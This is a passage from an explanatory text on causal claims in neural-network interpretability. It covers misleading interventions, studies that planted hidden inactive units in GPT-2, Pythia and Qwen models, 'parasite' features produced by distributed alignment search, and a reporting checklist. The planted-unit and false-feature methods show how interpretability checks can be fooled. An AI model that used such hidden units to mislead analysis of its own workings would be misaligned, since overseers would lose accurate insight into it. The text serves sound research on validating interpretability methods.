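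Their remedy is to measure the effect at several values of X, of which ablation is only one. The check described above already does this if we use more than two values. To learn whether a small total effect is the sum of two large effects that largely cancel, we can also freeze the later neurons one at a time. In the example, freezing J at its original value restores the effect of X to 0.4.

### Interventions that succeed by unintended routes

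An intervention can also activate a part of the network that real inputs almost never activate. Suppose the small network contains a neuron J = max(0, X − H − 6), and J feeds Y with a weight of 50. On real inputs X − H equals A − D, which exceeds 6 about once in 90,000 inputs, so J would probably be zero throughout a dataset of 10,000. If we set X to 3 on every input, J is positive whenever H is below −3, which happens on 1.7 per cent of them. X = 3 is an ordinary value, but real inputs rarely combine it with such a low H. J raises the average of Y under this intervention from 1.2 to about 1.63.

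Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built this situation into real language models. They planted hidden units in GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, and gave each unit a threshold slightly above the highest value its input reached on any test prompt, so the units stayed inactive on those prompts and the models behaved as before. By switching the units off after an intervention, they could tell exactly which successful interventions depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions, which changed the residual stream rather than single neurons, on two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and making a verb agree with its subject.

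We can check an intervention by measuring how far the altered activations are from natural ones at the place where we intervened, but two common distance measures were poor at picking out the successes that relied on planted units. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task.

Liu and Chen instead propose a test of the later neurons, called Hidden-Pathway Contribution. It repeats the intervention while clamping every later neuron to the range it shows on natural inputs with the same answer. If much of the effect disappears, the intervention probably relied on unnatural activity. In the small network, clamping would hold J at zero and bring the average of Y back to about 1.2. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted route pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every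 neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing combinations with those on similar natural inputs sometimes helped, but Liu and Chen regard this case as unsolved.

The risk is greatest when researchers train an intervention to succeed. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction in activation space where copying a model's position along that direction from one input to another produces the desired answer. When the more visible kinds of planted unit were present, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those units. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural downstream activity during the search reduced this share from nearly all to under 5 per cent.

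The problem seems to be rarer in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did for verb agreement, but only with a version of DAS that was prevented from using the genuine direction. The clamping test can't detect every unnatural route, so the true figures may be higher.

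Intervening along a learned direction can also mislead without producing unusual activations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a search can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that steers the output. In the small network, S has no effect on Y, while raising H by 1 raises Y by 1. If S and H are the axes of a plane, the joined direction, or "feature", can be the diagonal between them. Suppose two inputs have the same H but values of S that differ by 2. Copying the position along the diagonal from one input to the other changes both S and H by 1, so Y changes by 1. S then appears to control Y, although Y changed only because the intervention changed H.

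Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can make this kind of connection whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along one direction and another direction steers the output. They then made such a connection in practice in Pythia-1B, by training an intervention that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found an apparent "carry the one" feature for two-digit addition. Changing it altered the tens digit as a real carry would, but removing the two dimensions it occupied lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.1 per cent.

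One suggested check is to map how the output changes across the whole plane the search found. For a genuine feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, the direction that separated the inputs also changed the output. For the two false features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. A second check is to remove the feature, although a small effect isn't conclusive because later components may compensate.

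Someone who overwrites a single neuron doesn't search for a direction, so a false connection is much less likely. Sparse autoencoder features fall in between, because training chooses their directions, though not to produce a particular output. Sutter and colleagues suspect that an autoencoder could also merge two unrelated directions into one feature, but they didn't test this.

### What to report

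Interventions rest on assumptions too, and researchers rarely state them. *Position*, the 2026 paper on unstated assumptions in interpretability, audits ten well-known studies. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them. Eight relied partly or wholly on a performance measure, such as the size of a patching effect, without separately explaining why it identified the claimed mechanism. A large patching effect shows that something changed, but the change may have travelled by a route the researcher did not have in mind.

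A second audit of 30 studies also found no such section, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so this is weak evidence about the full papers. In 19 or 26 of the 30 studies, depending on how the audit resolved disagreements between coders, a performance measure took the place of an argument. The first audit used a single coder and ten deliberately selected studies. The figures show that the omission occurs in prominent work, but they don't establish how common it is.

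The paper proposes that authors say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For the effect of one neuron on another, this comes down to a short list:

| What to state | For X and Y in the small network |
|---|---|
| The question | The total effect on Y of raising X by 1, averaged over 10,000 inputs |
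| The graph and its source | Arrows from the network's equations, plus an assumed shared cause U behind A and C |
| The adjustment set | H, which blocks all four backdoor paths and is not a descendant of X |
| Overlap | 62.5 per cent of X's variance remains after adjusting for H |
| Unrecorded causes | U is unrecorded but acts only through A and C. A further cause could explain the whole estimate if it accounted for 42 per cent of the remaining variance in both X and Y |
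| The adjusted estimate | 0.40, with a standard error of 0.007 |
| The intervention check | X set to −2, 0 and 2 on the same inputs, with all later neurons free to respond, gives 0.40 |
| What would change the result | An omitted arrow from C to Y with a weight of 0.5 would raise the adjusted estimate to 0.60 but leave the intervention at 0.40 |

A researcher with only logged activations has to leave the intervention row empty. The researcher should then report that the estimate has not been checked by intervention and depends on the graph being right.
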